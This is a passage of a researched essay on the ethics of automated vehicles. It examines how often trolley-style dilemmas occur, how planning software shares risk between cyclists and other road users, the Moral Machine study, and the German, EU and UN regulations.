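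The favourable reading assumes that every dilemma would be recognisable from the crash reports, which is doubtful because the reports leave out so much. If only a share *p* of dilemmas would be recognisable, the limit becomes 3/(*pn*). To show that dilemmas are rarer than fatal crashes, *p* must be at least 62%. The table gives some alternatives, and its last row uses the four crashes with oncoming vehicles from the journalist's review. For four events, the rule replaces 3 with about 9.2.

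| Reading of the record | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| No dilemmas, and reports would reveal all of them | 1 per 90 million miles |
| No dilemmas found, but reports would reveal only half | 1 per 45 million miles |
| No dilemmas found, but reports would reveal only a tenth | 1 per 9 million miles |
| All four crashes with oncoming vehicles were dilemmas | 1 per 11 million miles |

Even the limit in the first row is weak. Applied to all the miles Americans drove in 2023, it would allow about 36,000 dilemmas a year. It also applies only to driving like Waymo's, which has been mostly on city streets and in places with little snow. These miles provide almost no evidence about fast or icy roads, where a car has the widest choice between braking and swerving.

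More driving will only slowly tighten the upper limit on the dilemma rate. The rough estimate from national crash records was one dilemma per 22 billion miles, counting only fatal crashes. To lower the limit to that rate, a fleet would need to drive about 66 billion miles with no dilemma. Waymo's total grew by about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and at that pace reaching 66 billion would take more than 300 years. The wait would be shorter because the fleet is growing. Still, researchers could learn more, and sooner, if Waymo published the options its software evaluated in the nine head-on crashes.

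## Sharing out risk in ordinary driving

Crash records are the main evidence on strict dilemmas, but risk trade-offs usually end without a crash. This raises a serious objection to any low count of dilemmas. If Goodall is right that these trade-offs are ethical choices, a car makes such choices on almost every trip, and nearly all of them are absent from crash records.

### A car between a lorry and a cyclist

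On a road with two lanes in its direction, an automated car carrying one passenger might pass between a lorry in the left lane and a cyclist riding along the right-hand edge. Moving further to the right makes the car less likely to hit the lorry but more likely to hit the cyclist.

The table uses invented numbers to compare two positions. Suppose a collision with the lorry has a 50% chance of seriously injuring the car's passenger and a 5% chance of seriously injuring the lorry driver. A collision with the cyclist has a 60% chance of seriously injuring the cyclist and hurts nobody else. Multiplying these chances by the number of collisions gives each person's risk.

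| Per million passes | Nearer the lorry | Nearer the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the lorry | 4 | 1 |
| Collisions with the cyclist | 2 | 4 |
| Serious injuries: car passenger | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Serious injuries: lorry driver | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Serious injuries: cyclist | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Total serious injuries | 3.4 | 2.95 |

Passing nearer the cyclist gives the lower total, but it doubles the cyclist's risk. Nearly all the benefit goes to the passenger, whose risk falls by three-quarters. A designer who programmed the car only to minimise total harm would get this result without deciding that cyclists should carry more of the risk.

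### Managing risk instead of solving trolley cases

Goodall proposes risk management as an alternative to trolley cases. The software would score ordinary manoeuvres by probability and harm, just as it would score the paths on his bridge. He still thinks trolley cases are useful for testing a rule, but he worries that critics can dismiss the whole subject by attacking the cases' unrealistic premise. Risk management does not require outcomes to be certain, and investigators could check the car's calculation after a crash.

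Its weakness, listed in the table, is that a total does not show who benefits from a risk or whether the people exposed to it agreed. Goodall recognises this, and wants companies to explain and justify how their software shares out risk.

Companies have considered such choices. Krügel and Uhl describe a Google patent in which an automated car moves away from a truck on one side, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. The patent also allows for keeping more distance from vulnerable road users, which could require moving the opposite way. A patent shows only what a company has thought of, so we can't tell from this one how Waymo's cars drive.

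### Small choices repeated across a fleet

On any single pass, the difference in risk between the two positions is tiny, but these differences add up across a fleet. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) call this a statistical trolley in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. If the same situation occurs often enough, some collisions are bound to happen, and the software's settings affect who is in them.

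Suppose a fleet passes between a lorry and a cyclist ten million times a year. On the invented numbers, keeping nearer the lorry seriously injures 12 cyclists and 22 people in vehicles, while keeping nearer the cyclist seriously injures 24 cyclists and five or six people in vehicles. Moving from the first setting to the second therefore injures 12 more cyclists and spares 16 or 17 people in vehicles, which looks a lot like a trolley case.

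The likeness is incomplete, because nobody knows in advance who the 12 cyclists will be. Krügel and Uhl add that treating collisions as certain hides a trade-off between how likely a collision is and how severe it would be. As a third option, the fleet can wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone by.

Waiting 20 seconds at each of ten million passes a year adds up to about 56,000 hours of delay. Even on the generous assumption that waiting removes all the risk, that is about 1,600 hours for each serious injury prevented, compared with passing nearer the lorry, and somebody has to decide whether the delay is worth it.

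Himmelreich, in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, argues that questions like this, which arise at crossings, turns and junctions, are harder and more important than trolley cases. At anything above walking pace, a car may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is too slow for practical travel. Engineers therefore have to choose how much safety to give up for mobility, and Himmelreich regards their choice as a policy because it applies to every car that runs the software.

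The crash near a Santa Monica school is a real example. Before the girl appeared, the software had already chosen how fast to pass a line of cars, and driving slightly slower would probably have prevented the crash.

### What people in Germany preferred

In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany where a self-driving car should drive between two other road users. Participants dragged a picture of the car left or right, in 99 steps. Bars on the screen showed that moving closer to one side made a collision there more likely, and that the middle position had the lowest overall risk. The chance of a collision was always very small, but any collision would kill everyone involved.

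There were 29 situations, and each participant saw only one. In 24 of them, the car drove between two other cars carrying varying numbers of people. In the other five, a cyclist was on the right. Some participants had to imagine sitting in the self-driving car.

On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a higher overall chance of a collision to make the deadliest one less likely. They did much the same when they imagined being on board, although leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. This is surprising because in earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, people preferred to ride in cars that protected them no matter what. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain it, because when the researchers invited 108 people back, 92% correctly answered that the middle was safest for the self-driving car.

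The shifts were modest, though. Each one-unit increase in the ratio of people on the two sides moved an empty car about 2.2 steps and a car with the participant on board about 1.6. The participants were in no real danger, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the survey with money at stake.

The sample is also less representative than it sounds. In an earlier version of the paper, Krügel and Uhl report that 4,104 people started the survey, but only the 1,807 who answered both control questions correctly could continue. The 56% who were excluded may have had different views.

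Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but that difference could be due to chance. When the car on the left held more people, participants moved closer to the cyclist. The survey is of little use for the lorry case because it treated every collision as fatal to everyone, which removed the cyclist's greater vulnerability.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that companies could train driving software on citizens' judgements, obtained in a popular vote. However, a majority of drivers could vote to put more risk on a minority of cyclists, and 78% of the study's participants drove regularly.

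### Putting the weights into software

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that shares out risk explicitly. At each time step, the planner generates many possible trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point. A neural network predicts where other road users may go, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate the chance of hitting each of them.

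It then estimates the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using a model fitted to US crash data. One of the main inputs is how much each party's speed would change in the collision:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{\text{rel}}$$

Here *m* is mass and *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the speed of one party relative to the other. If a 1.5-tonne car hits a 15-tonne lorry, the car undergoes 91% of the total change in speed and the lorry 9%. If the same car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 94%. The model treats people without a vehicle around them separately and, by design, does not use age or gender.

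The planner also has a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. It allows a trajectory above the limit only if nothing better is available, so a car might stay behind a cyclist because overtaking is too dangerous. Among the trajectories that remain, it weighs comfort and travel time against a risk cost with four parts:

- the average risk to everyone involved;
- the average difference in risk between each pair of people;
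- the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

Applying the first three to the lorry and the cyclist shows how they can conflict:

| Part of the risk cost | Nearer the lorry | Nearer the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk (per million passes) | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Average difference (per million passes) | 1.20 | 1.57 |
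| Worst possible harm (0 to 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average risk is lower when the car passes nearer the cyclist, but the average difference is smaller when it passes nearer the lorry. The worst possible harm is the same in both positions because it doesn't depend on probability. With equal weights, the car moves towards the lorry. It moves back towards the cyclist if the weight on differences falls below about 41% of the weight on average risk.

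Geisslinger and colleagues apply a small responsibility discount to the risks to drivers of motor vehicles, regardless of how they behave, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. In the invented case, discounting the risks to the passenger and the lorry driver by more than about 27% would move the car away from the cyclist, even if the planner only minimised total risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues do not say what the weights or the maximum acceptable risk should be, and want society to agree on them. For their tests, they left out responsibility and weighted the other principles equally. They ran 2,000 simulations, comparing their planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks, the car's own risk was similar with both planners, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks with the new planner. They still faced more risk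 than other road users, because a collision hurts them more.

In simulated collisions, however, the harm to other road users as a group was about the same with both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of collisions. The results show that their planner can reduce the risk it calculates, but they are weaker evidence that it would prevent injuries.

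*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) objects that such planners estimate risk only from the car's viewpoint. Another driver may not see an automated car coming through a blind spot, so a manoeuvre that the planner rates as safe can be much less predictable to that driver. The paper's own planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do.

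In tests on 683 scenarios, the planner minimised the car's risk, other people's risk, or an average of the two. Minimising the average instead of only the car's risk raised the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result, because it put so much risk on the car.

These percentages depend on uncertainty levels that the researchers chose by hand, and the other road users did not react to the car. About 80% of the scenarios were at T-junctions, so the study is only indirect evidence about passing a cyclist.

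### Crossing a line to pass a cyclist

A car that waits behind a cyclist can create other conflicts. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 specialists a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger had an important meeting. The opposite lane was empty, but a double yellow line prohibited crossing into it.

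Those who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited traffic law and safety. Only one, a specialist in law, said it *should* stay behind. Several others thought it should cross the line, also for safety reasons. They argued that a car following closely can make a cyclist uncomfortable and that holding up traffic can be dangerous.

The interviewers asked what would happen next, so opinions about what should happen came only from people who volunteered them. Those opinions are useful as a list of reasons, but they don't show what most specialists think.

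In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar situation. Their software scores from 0 to 1 how well the car's behaviour suits a driver in a hurry, a cyclist who wants space, and a policymaker who wants cars to stay in lane. If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new plan.

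Without these scores, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With them, it stopped waiting after 11.5 seconds, crossed into the other lane and arrived after 18 seconds. The driver's score triggered the change. The researchers had assumed that a driver tolerates ten seconds of close following, and this assumption largely determined when the car broke the rule.

The scores show that the three interests conflict, but not which should take priority. Suryana and colleagues leave that question to future work. They also acknowledge that the thresholds do not capture how drivers judge whether it is safe to pass when there is oncoming traffic.

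### Whether these cases answer the frequency question

The lorry and cyclist case has several features of a strict dilemma. The car has more than one path, the paths put different people at risk, and its sensors can detect everyone involved. But a strict dilemma also requires an unavoidable collision, and at least 999,994 of every million passes end without one. Waiting is probably also safer for everyone.

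Counting such cases as dilemmas therefore changes the question, and gives no reason to revise an estimate of how often strict dilemmas occur.

The wider count of trade-offs isn't very informative in itself. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes automated driving as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, unlike the single choice in a trolley case. If a car takes five seconds to pass a cyclist and updates its plan ten times a second, it has made one trade-off or fifty, depending on how one counts. It is more useful to ask how much risk the software shifts, and onto whom.

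A group of 14 experts appointed by the European Commission reached a similar view in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). They say dilemmas are rare and are not the most urgent ethical issue in automated vehicle safety.

The same software settings can still govern both kinds of choice. When no acceptable trajectory remains, Geisslinger's planner ignores comfort and travel time and chooses by weighted risk alone. The weights that determine how closely it passes a cyclist would then also determine whom it hits in a strict dilemma, unless the company overrides them with a rule such as braking in lane.

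### Who bears the remaining harm

Waymo's crash figures suggest that its cars have not made streets safer for people in vehicles at the expense of everyone else. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were involved in 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 20% expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's cars had 81–92% fewer injury crashes with each group than human drivers would have had.

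This appears to satisfy the European experts' first requirement, that automated vehicles should not increase the risk of harm to road users compared with human driving. But it cannot show whether another setting would have shared out the remaining risk more fairly. Suppose human drivers hit 20 cyclists per million passes in the lorry case. A position that reduced this to four would cut collisions by 80%, and one that reduced it to two would cut them by 90%. Both would look like large improvements, although the first is twice as dangerous for the cyclist as the second. The experts warn that simple comparisons of injury rates per kilometre can mislead.

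Counting collisions is also a slow way to detect such a difference. A company would need about 11 million passes at each setting to have a good chance of distinguishing two collisions per million passes from four. The cars' sensors already measure the gap to the cyclist on every pass, so a few thousand passes would show how much room the software usually leaves. Companies could publish these gaps along with the car's speed, whether a lorry was alongside, and how often the car waited. That would fit the European recommendation, reported in Robohub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, that companies demonstrate safety gains publicly, using shared methods and data.

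Records of waiting times at crossings would help too. Himmelreich cites research in Portland that found that twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white pedestrians before they could cross, and that Black pedestrians waited a third longer. Software that learns from human drivers could copy this pattern without causing any crashes. Companies could compare waiting times between neighbourhoods fairly easily, but checking for differences by race would mean classifying the people their cameras film, which raises the privacy problem that worried Davnall.

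## The Moral Machine experiment and the charge that dilemmas divert safety work

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid killing someone. It is better known outside the field than practical matters such as the space a robotaxi leaves beside a cyclist. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

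In each scenario the car either stays on course or swerves, and each choice kills a different group of up to five characters. In the example that Awad and colleagues print, the car's brakes have suddenly failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

Visitors judged 13 scenarios per session, 12 of which the site drew from about 26 million possibilities. The scenarios varied in nine ways: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

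Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which would mean sparing the young about three times in four if the two groups always faced each other. They also favoured people crossing legally, women, fit people and people of high status, and slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers.

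Preferences varied by region. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one that includes most of Latin America. Participants from countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that participants were self-selected, and collecting 40 million answers does not correct for that.

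### What the scenarios take for granted

| In the Moral Machine | On the road |
|---|---|
| The brakes have failed | Brakes were the critical reason in about one US crash in 200 |
| There are exactly two options | The car can brake, steer or do both, or it may have no choice at all |
| Everyone's age and sex are known, and sometimes their occupation | Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian |
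| Each option kills particular people for certain | Injuries depend on speed, angle and how people move |
| Visitors can take as long as they like | The car has a second or two at most |

Awad and colleagues call the certainty "technologically unrealistic" but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. They also write that the frequency of such dilemmas is "extremely hard to estimate", partly because drivers who survive a crash may not have realised they faced one. That fits the simulator experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, in which none of the 16 drivers described the event as an ethical choice.

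Offering only two options also affects the answers. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues gave 406 people eight similar dilemmas with a third option, "no preference". Participants chose it 19% of the time, but they still tended to spare the larger group and people who were obeying the law.

Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine's format produced people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally. When they gave people the option to say that a car should ignore age, sex and status, most chose it.

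The Moral Machine also gave its visitors no option to brake. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not that gave the best outcome. They therefore designed their own scenarios so that an emergency stop was impossible. Much of the public thus seems to choose the engineers' answer, braking in lane, when researchers offer it. The Moral Machine is poor evidence that its visitors want cars to rank victims, although it is good evidence of how they rank victims themselves when they have to.

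### The case against using dilemmas

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) makes the charge of misdirection most directly. It argues that dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use, are the wrong method for making decisions about safety, and should not inform engineering or policy.

A rough calculation suggests one practical danger in ignoring that advice. If one in 390 drivers in fatal crashes faced a strict dilemma, as estimated earlier, software that identified dilemmas with 99% accuracy would almost always detect the one real case among those 390 drivers, but it would also raise about four false alarms. In milder emergencies, where dilemmas are presumably rarer still, false alarms would outnumber real cases by far more. A false alarm might make a car swerve into someone when it had no need to choose a victim, which could not happen if the car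 always braked in its lane.

Heather Roff, who wrote the Brookings paper on trolley cases, bases her objection on how the software works. She expects automated cars to use a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car has incomplete information about the world, so it assigns probabilities to the world's possible states. It takes an action, receives new observations, updates the probabilities and acts again. Through training it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on the current probabilities to earn the highest expected reward over time.

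A driving system trained with rewards would have to practise a trolley case hundreds or thousands of times to learn what to do. Somebody would also have to define the right answer beforehand so the software could be rewarded for reaching it, and philosophers don't agree on one. Roff concludes that people should examine the rewards engineers choose and how much safety they demand.

Roff's description of driving is accurate, but it doesn't rule out dilemmas. A car that updates its plan ten times a second can still reach a moment when every remaining path ends in a collision. The lack of an agreed answer is equally a problem for the choices she considers more important, such as how much risk to put on a cyclist.

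In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a system with, but philosophers design thought experiments to test a principle or bring out an intuition, and the Moral Machine's data record only what people said they preferred. A car that matched the majority would score well even if the majority was wrong. This is a strong objection to training cars on the Moral Machine's results, but Awad and colleagues do not propose doing so. They want policymakers to know the public's preferences, but not necessarily to follow them.

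Some of the critics propose an alternative in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021). De Freitas, Censi and colleagues would still put a car in revealing situations, but ones that traffic actually produces. When a human passes a driving test, people presume the driver has enough common sense for situations the test left out. They argue that an automated car should not get that presumption, so examiners should test its common sense as well as its knowledge of the rules of the road. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* lists the qualities they want: safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

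The car stuck behind a slow cyclist at a double yellow line would make a good common-sense test, but it also shows that such tests do not avoid disputes about values. The specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the car should stay behind the line, which is more uniform, or cross it, which may be more reasonable.

### The case for keeping them

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that even unlikely events are bound to happen once there are millions of automated cars, and that the software needs a rule for such events even if none ever occurs. The first point is probably right, since the rough estimate for US drivers in fatal crashes was 150 dilemmas a year, and the low estimate was still six. The second is right too, but the rule can be as short as "brake and stay in lane".

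They also argue that public expectations matter however rare dilemmas are, because people may refuse to buy a car whose rules they dislike. In one of their surveys, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 if the government did not regulate whom the car should protect and 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths. If those answers predicted real purchases, such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

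That condition is doubtful. Participants answered questions in 2015 about cars that nobody could buy, just after reading about being killed in one. Robotaxi passengers today do not choose an ethical setting, and many may never think about it.

Keeling answers an early version of *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*. He accepts that trolley cases will not help anyone build a car that avoids harm better, but compares this complaint to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. He thinks their purpose is to test the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist skids towards a crowd, and more people would die if the car braked than if it hit the rider. Most people would presumably still let the car brake, so something besides the total harm must matter.

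The argument works against anyone who accepts that claim, but De Freitas and his co-authors wrote only that avoiding harm is the *main* safety goal. A driver can have that goal and still accept that some ways of achieving it are not permitted.

Keeling responds more convincingly to the objection that real crashes involve uncertainty and trolley cases do not. Trolley cases can help set the scores in Goodall's formula for how bad each outcome is, for example when deciding whether killing a bystander is worse than failing to save somebody. They don't help with the formula's probabilities, which engineers have to estimate from sensors and crash data. Every planner that trades off risks needs scores for outcomes, even if it never faces a dilemma.

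Deriving an answer from the cases is harder. Keeling suggests that designers could consider a principle from Frances Kamm, which permits killing one person if the same event that kills them saves a larger number, but forbids using their death merely as a means. The principle permits diverting a trolley, and it seems to permit swerving away from five pedestrians into one. Lawlor thinks the car should stay in its lane, and that the real trolley problem is to explain how this could be right if diverting the trolley is also right.

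### What the experts said

For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 people who develop, deploy or regulate automated vehicles, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing them. They describe the study as the first empirical research on these experts' ethical opinions.

The interviewers put two cases to each expert. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls into the car's path, and the car can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. They then changed details, for example by adding people or making someone a child, to see whether the expert's answer changed.

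| Reason for keeping or changing an answer | Experts |
|---|---|
| Saving more lives | 17 |
| Obeying the rules of the road | 10 |
| Who was responsible for the risk | 10 |
| Whether someone was a good person or valuable to society | 5 |
| Protecting the car's occupants | 3 |

Some experts gave practical reasons. One would steer towards a single pedestrian because a group's movements are harder to predict. Another would keep the car between its lane markings because programmers would soon run out of exceptions to list. Eight said the car should hit the boulder, however many people it was carrying, because an occupant had accepted the risk of travelling by car and the pedestrian had not.

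Six experts avoided the question even when pressed. One said the car might brake in time, and another wanted it to decide based on how it distributed risk. Engineers and critics of trolley cases seriously make similar points, although these answers look like evasions in an interview about dilemmas.

The numbers in the table do not rank the reasons by importance, because each expert got different follow-up questions and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. The interviews also do not show how any car is programmed. But they do show a risk in having no explicit company policy, because a car's behaviour could then depend on which engineer wrote the code, and a few of these experts would consider whether the victim was a good person.

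### Was anything diverted?

The charge of misdirection combines three claims that need different evidence: that dilemmas diverted researchers, that they diverted developers' safety work, and that they damaged public trust.

Dilemmas got a lot of attention even before the Moral Machine existed, at least in one expert's experience. Bryant Walker Smith wrote in Robohub that in late 2014 the question he heard most from journalists, regulators and academics was whom a car should kill. An influential working group he belonged to briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

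The attention dilemmas received does not show that they diverted safety work, though. Four of the Moral Machine paper's eight authors worked at the MIT Media Lab, and the others worked in psychology, economics and human evolutionary biology. They were studying public opinion, and there is no sign that they would otherwise have worked on lidar or braking. Dilemmas more plausibly drew ethicists away from everyday driving. Some dilemma researchers accept part of this criticism. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* concedes that such cases "largely exaggerate" the decisions cars will face, and recommends studying questions such as how aggressively a car should overtake.

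Work on dilemmas sometimes led to work on ordinary risk. Bonnefon, a co-author of the Moral Machine paper, helped develop the idea of the statistical trolley. He also chaired the European Commission's expert group, which said dilemmas were not the most urgent ethical issue. Nobody appears to have counted papers or grants in a way that would show whether research on dilemmas displaced other work or brought new people into the field.

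There is even less evidence that developers neglected safety work. Andrew Chatham, the engineer who recommended braking, described his aim in Techdirt as "to prevent us from getting in that situation". Waymo's *Challenges for the evaluation of automated driving* reports that the company had trouble running some standard crash-avoidance tests because its car slowed down before any conflict arose. In tests with a hidden pedestrian, the car could detect the target before it moved. Both accounts come from people with an interest in looking careful, but the work they describe is about avoiding conflicts rather than choosing victims. One of Milford's experts said of the numbers and trade-offs involved, "I've not thought about this enough", which would be surprising if dilemmas were taking up engineers' time.

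The crash investigations also offer no support for the charge, since neither NTSB's report on Tempe nor Exponent's on San Francisco mentions work on dilemmas as a cause. Uber's one-second delay before braking, an ordinary design choice, could have used more ethical scrutiny. Direct evidence of diversion would have to come from companies' budgets or staff hours, which they do not publish.

In *Enough with the Trolley problem, already*, Templeton points out that a rule to spare children over adults would require cars to tell tall children from short adults, all for an "almost-never-happens problem". If regulators later wrote the Moral Machine's preferences into law, developers would have to build that ability.

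The claim about trust also has little evidence behind it. In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) suggest that publicity for this research "could be contributing to public distrust", but they don't present this as a finding. Anthony also co-founded a company that worked on automated driving.

Tolmeijer and colleagues come closest to testing it. They asked participants how likely they would be to use an automated car after reading a description of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.56 for neutral descriptions, 0.43 for those that emphasised crashes, and 0.69 for those that compared the crashes with human drivers' record. So a few sentences can change how willing people say they are to use automated cars. But the descriptions were about crash statistics, not dilemmas, and every participant had already judged eight dilemmas.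 Without a comparison group that had seen none, the study cannot show whether the dilemmas affected people's willingness to use the cars.

AAA's surveys of American drivers suggest that real crashes affect trust in self-driving cars more than discussion of dilemmas does. The share who were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% late that year, while the Moral Machine was still collecting answers. It rose to 73% in April 2018, just after the death in Tempe. Many other things changed over those months, so this evidence is only suggestive. A cheap experiment could test the idea properly by showing some people an article about a dilemma, others an article about braking and others neither, then asking them all how much they trust the cars.

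### What the German rules say

If dilemmas had taken over safety work, they should also take up a lot of space in the regulations that a car must meet before a company can sell or operate it.

Germany has gone furthest in writing rules about dilemmas. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. One requires designers to prevent dilemmas as far as the technology allows. In another, the commission says that a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to standardise. The commission prohibits any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable crash. It also says that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which is close to Lawlor's argument for keeping cars off the pavement.

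Commentators disagree about whether the commission allows a car to save the larger number of people. Awad and colleagues think it leaves the question open, while Milford and colleagues think it rejects sacrificing innocent people to save others. Both readings have some basis, because the commission prohibits offsetting victims against one another but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The most natural interpretation is that a designer may adopt a policy that will injure fewer people over many trips, but the car may not choose a particular person to sacrifice.

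The ban on considering age conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the Moral Machine experiment. Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child. Bigman and Gray's results suggest the public might accept the ban more easily than Awad and colleagues expect.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this a legal requirement. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk whichever way the car goes, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

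This law requires very little extra engineering. A car has to tell people from objects anyway, and it can obey the ban on using personal characteristics by never estimating anyone's age. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains the same ban. It also forbids a car to put the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside. Compliance with that rule is harder to check, because an inspector would have to know how the planning software weighs risks to each group.

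### What approval tests measure

UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. Its tests include staying in lane, following another vehicle, stopping for an obstacle and reacting when another vehicle cuts in. For a slower vehicle cutting in, the car has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is longer than

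$$t = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where *v*<sub>rel</sub> is how fast the car is closing on the other vehicle. This is the stopping-distance formula in another form. It gives the car 0.35 seconds to respond and then assumes braking at 6 m/s², or about 0.6 g. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, the limit is 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m.

If the other vehicle cuts in closer than that, the regulation does not require the car to avoid the collision. Strict dilemmas would arise mostly in those cases, so a car could pass this test without any dilemma affecting the result. The original regulation also allows an emergency swerve only if the car stays within its lane markings, which is nearly the rule Davnall and Lawlor recommend.

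On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted much broader rules for automated driving. They consist of two documents, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Both require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to the forum's March 2026 session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, they require a company to have an audited safety management system, present a documented argument that its vehicle is safe, and monitor the vehicle on the road, and they do not rely mainly on pass-or-fail tests.

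The rules take effect in late July 2026 according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but in January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The later date fits the usual procedure for a UN Regulation, which comes into force at least six months after the UN notifies member countries. Some countries, including Canada, must also pass their own regulations first.

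ERTICO's list of key points covers safety management, testing, safety cases and monitoring, but not choosing between victims. This is weak evidence about the full text, since a short list could easily omit a clause like Germany's. The human benchmark probably favours braking in any case, because a competent driver with less than a second to react is not expected to compare victims. A system that brakes promptly in its lane would be hard to fault by that standard.

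These rules suggest that dilemmas have not taken over safety regulation. Germany and the EU deal with them in a few sentences, mostly by forbidding cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics, as the Moral Machine asked its visitors to do. The detailed requirements in Regulation 157 cover detection, following distance and braking. The rules are weaker evidence about companies, which may work on things that no rule requires.

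The new monitoring requirement could also produce evidence of how often dilemmas occur. After a serious crash, the carmaker could report which paths the software considered and who was in each one. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which a UN working group planned to discuss in September 2026, is meant to advise companies on what evidence to provide, and could call for these details.
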